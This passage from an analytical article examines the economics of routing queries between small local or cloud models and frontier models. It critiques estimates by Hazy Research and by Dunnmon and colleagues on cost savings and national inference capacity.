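|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4 | 46.7 | 44.5 |

Earlier research suggests that a router can pick the right model 70–85% of the time, so savings of about 60% look achievable. But the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model, which protects answer quality. A real router will sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user will get a poor answer or have to ask again.

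Hazy Research attributes most of the gain to using smaller models, not to better local hardware, and found that cloud chips run the same model more efficiently. Its cost figures can't reflect a local hardware advantage, because it used OpenRouter's cloud prices even for the small models' answers. The 59% figure therefore excludes the cost of buying a Mac or phone and the electricity to run it.

By a rough calculation, where the small models run has little effect on the savings. In the simulation, they could handle 80.7% of queries. If all of those went to Qwen3-8B in the cloud, at 0.017 cents instead of 0.11, the total cost would fall by about 68%, close to the simulation's best case, without any local hardware.

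Phone-sized models account for much of the possible saving. On the chat questions, adding models of up to 4 billion parameters cut costs by 65%, and adding models of up to 8 billion cut them by 81%. On the reasoning questions, the savings were 53% and 61%. These figures appear to be based on the assumption that the router is always right.

### Could idle computers add to the country's capacity?

*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, makes a much larger claim for local hardware, estimating that using the AI chips already in American homes and offices would immediately add 30–40% to the nation's inference capacity. The paper shares several authors with the Hazy Research study and argues that the government should encourage local inference to help the United States compete with China.

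Their text mentions phones, but the calculation covers only PCs and Macs. It assumes about 70 million machines, each capable of 150 trillion operations per second, and 14 million data-centre chips, each capable of about 2,000 trillion:

(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) ≈ 38%

The 38% figure compares arithmetic speed, most of which goes unused when a PC generates text for one person. On the B200, batching increased the number of queries answered per hour about 41-fold. If a similar advantage applied across the country, the PCs would add closer to 1% for the same models.

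The estimate also treats the machines as a shared pool. Owners can use their idle laptops to answer their own questions, but most have few to ask. To use the rest of a laptop's capacity, its owner would have to let strangers run their queries on it, which would raise problems of privacy, reliability and payment. Data centres have also grown since the estimate, which used a forecast of the number of chips at the end of 2025.

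Dunnmon and colleagues argue that hybrid inference could answer two to four times as many queries as data centres alone. Most of the gain again comes from using smaller models, since they assume that the local model needs about a sixth as much computing per query as the cloud model. Their estimate peaks at 3.2 times with a router that is right 80% of the time and falls to 2.6 times with a perfect one, because the perfect router sends the PCs more work than they can handle.

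The electricity argument for local models is stronger. Data centres wait years for grid connections. A local answer may use more energy than a batched cloud answer, but it does not require a new substation because homes and offices are already connected.

### Small models wherever they run

It makes little difference to a company that sells frontier models whether customers switch to a small model on a phone or one in the cloud. If a customer buys 1,000 frontier answers at 1 cent each, and a small model could give 800 of them, switching those 800 would cut the company's frontier sales from $10 to $2 in either case.

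| Where the 800 easier answers run | Frontier company receives | Provider of the small model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $10.00 | – |
| Small model in the cloud | $2.00 | $0.14 |
| Phones | $2.00 | – |

The frontier company loses $8 whether the small model runs on a phone or in the cloud. Data-centre owners gain only 14 cents in sales if those 800 answers stay in the cloud. The threat to frontier revenue is therefore small models in general, including those that run on phones.

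That weakens the bear case in its original form, because customers could already buy small-model answers for almost nothing in August 2025. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic still more than tripled between January and August 2026, and most of the money went on frontier models. Cutting the price from 0.017 cents to zero is unlikely to change customers' minds. On-device AI would have to win them over in some other way, such as by being private, working offline or being the phone's default.

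Developers have a stronger reason to switch. The developer of an app with a million users who each ask ten questions a day would pay about $630,000 a year for Qwen3-8B in the cloud, but nothing for a model already on the phone. Over four years, the cloud answers would cost $2.5 million, while the extra memory in a million phones costs $56 million. Phone owners pay for that memory, so the developer still saves money.
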